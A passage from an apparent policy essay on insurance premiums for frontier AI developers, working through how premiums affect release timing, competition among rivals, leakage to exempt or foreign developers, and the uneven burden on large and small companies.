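Lower activity could be a good result, since some training runs might do more expected harm than good. But Trout wants to keep premiums affordable partly because frontier AI could bring large benefits to people who don't pay for it, and a high charge could stop a training run whose benefits to society outweighed its risks. A government would need to estimate both the benefits and the risks to know which kind of project it was stopping.

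### If every rival pays, or only some

Nearly half the cost of the one-month delay came from customers who left for a rival. If every developer held back its new model for the same month, those customers would have no better model to switch to. Each developer would lose only the $417 million from postponed sales, and the differential needed would fall from $792 million to $387 million. In the case where 5% of customers leave for two years, it would fall from $4.4 billion to the same $387 million.

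Charging every developer the same premium wouldn't be enough to make them delay their releases. Suppose each would save $600 million on its premium by waiting a month to release its model. They would all be better off if they all waited, but a developer whose rivals were waiting could win their customers by releasing first. If those customers were worth $405 million in profit, waiting would cost it $822 million in total, more than the $630 million it would save through a lower premium and smaller uninsured losses. Each developer would therefore release its model without waiting.

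A rule that applied to every developer at once could solve the problem. An insurer that covered them all might refuse to cover any new model until its developer had tested it for an extra month. If the law required cover, no developer could gain by skipping the testing to release first, so developers would have less reason to resist the rule and might even ask for it.

Some developers would probably avoid the premium, however. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's sales growth has slowed because of competition from OpenAI and from cheaper models, many of them Chinese. If American developers had to pay a $10 billion premium and passed it all on to customers, a company with $81 billion in sales would raise its prices by about 12%. Customers might use AI less, but some would switch to a developer that didn't pay the premium.

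That could make the premium counterproductive if the exempt developer was more dangerous. Suppose a premium leads a developer to halve its yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, but some of its customers move to an exempt rival that would have a 2% risk if it served all of them. If risk rises in proportion to use and a share *s* of the customers moves, the total risk is

**(1 − *s*) × 0.5% + *s* × 2%**

The total risk stays below the original 1% as long as fewer than a third of the customers switch to the rival. If a tenth switch, the total risk is 0.65%, so the premium still reduces risk overall. The risk would be higher if the extra revenue helped the rival train a more dangerous model sooner.

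A government could reduce the problem by requiring cover for every model sold in its market, wherever the developer was based. Ports used a similar rule against uninsured tankers. The requirement would work less well for models that anyone can download, because the developer may sell nothing in the country and have no reason to buy a policy. The government could require cover from the cloud companies that run those models for customers, but it would struggle to reach people who run them on their own computers.

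A premium can also burden developers unevenly when they all pay the same amount. Alphabet's third-quarter revenue was about $127 billion, judging by the share that Rijo says it spent on equipment. At that rate, a $2 billion yearly premium would be about 0.4% of Alphabet's annual sales, but 4% of OpenAI's. Alphabet could pay it out of its advertising profits, while OpenAI might have to raise more money from investors who expect faster growth in return. A flat premium could therefore put the most pressure on the developers that already have the most reason to hurry. Charging by the size and riskiness of each model would treat developers more equally, but would again require someone to measure the risk.
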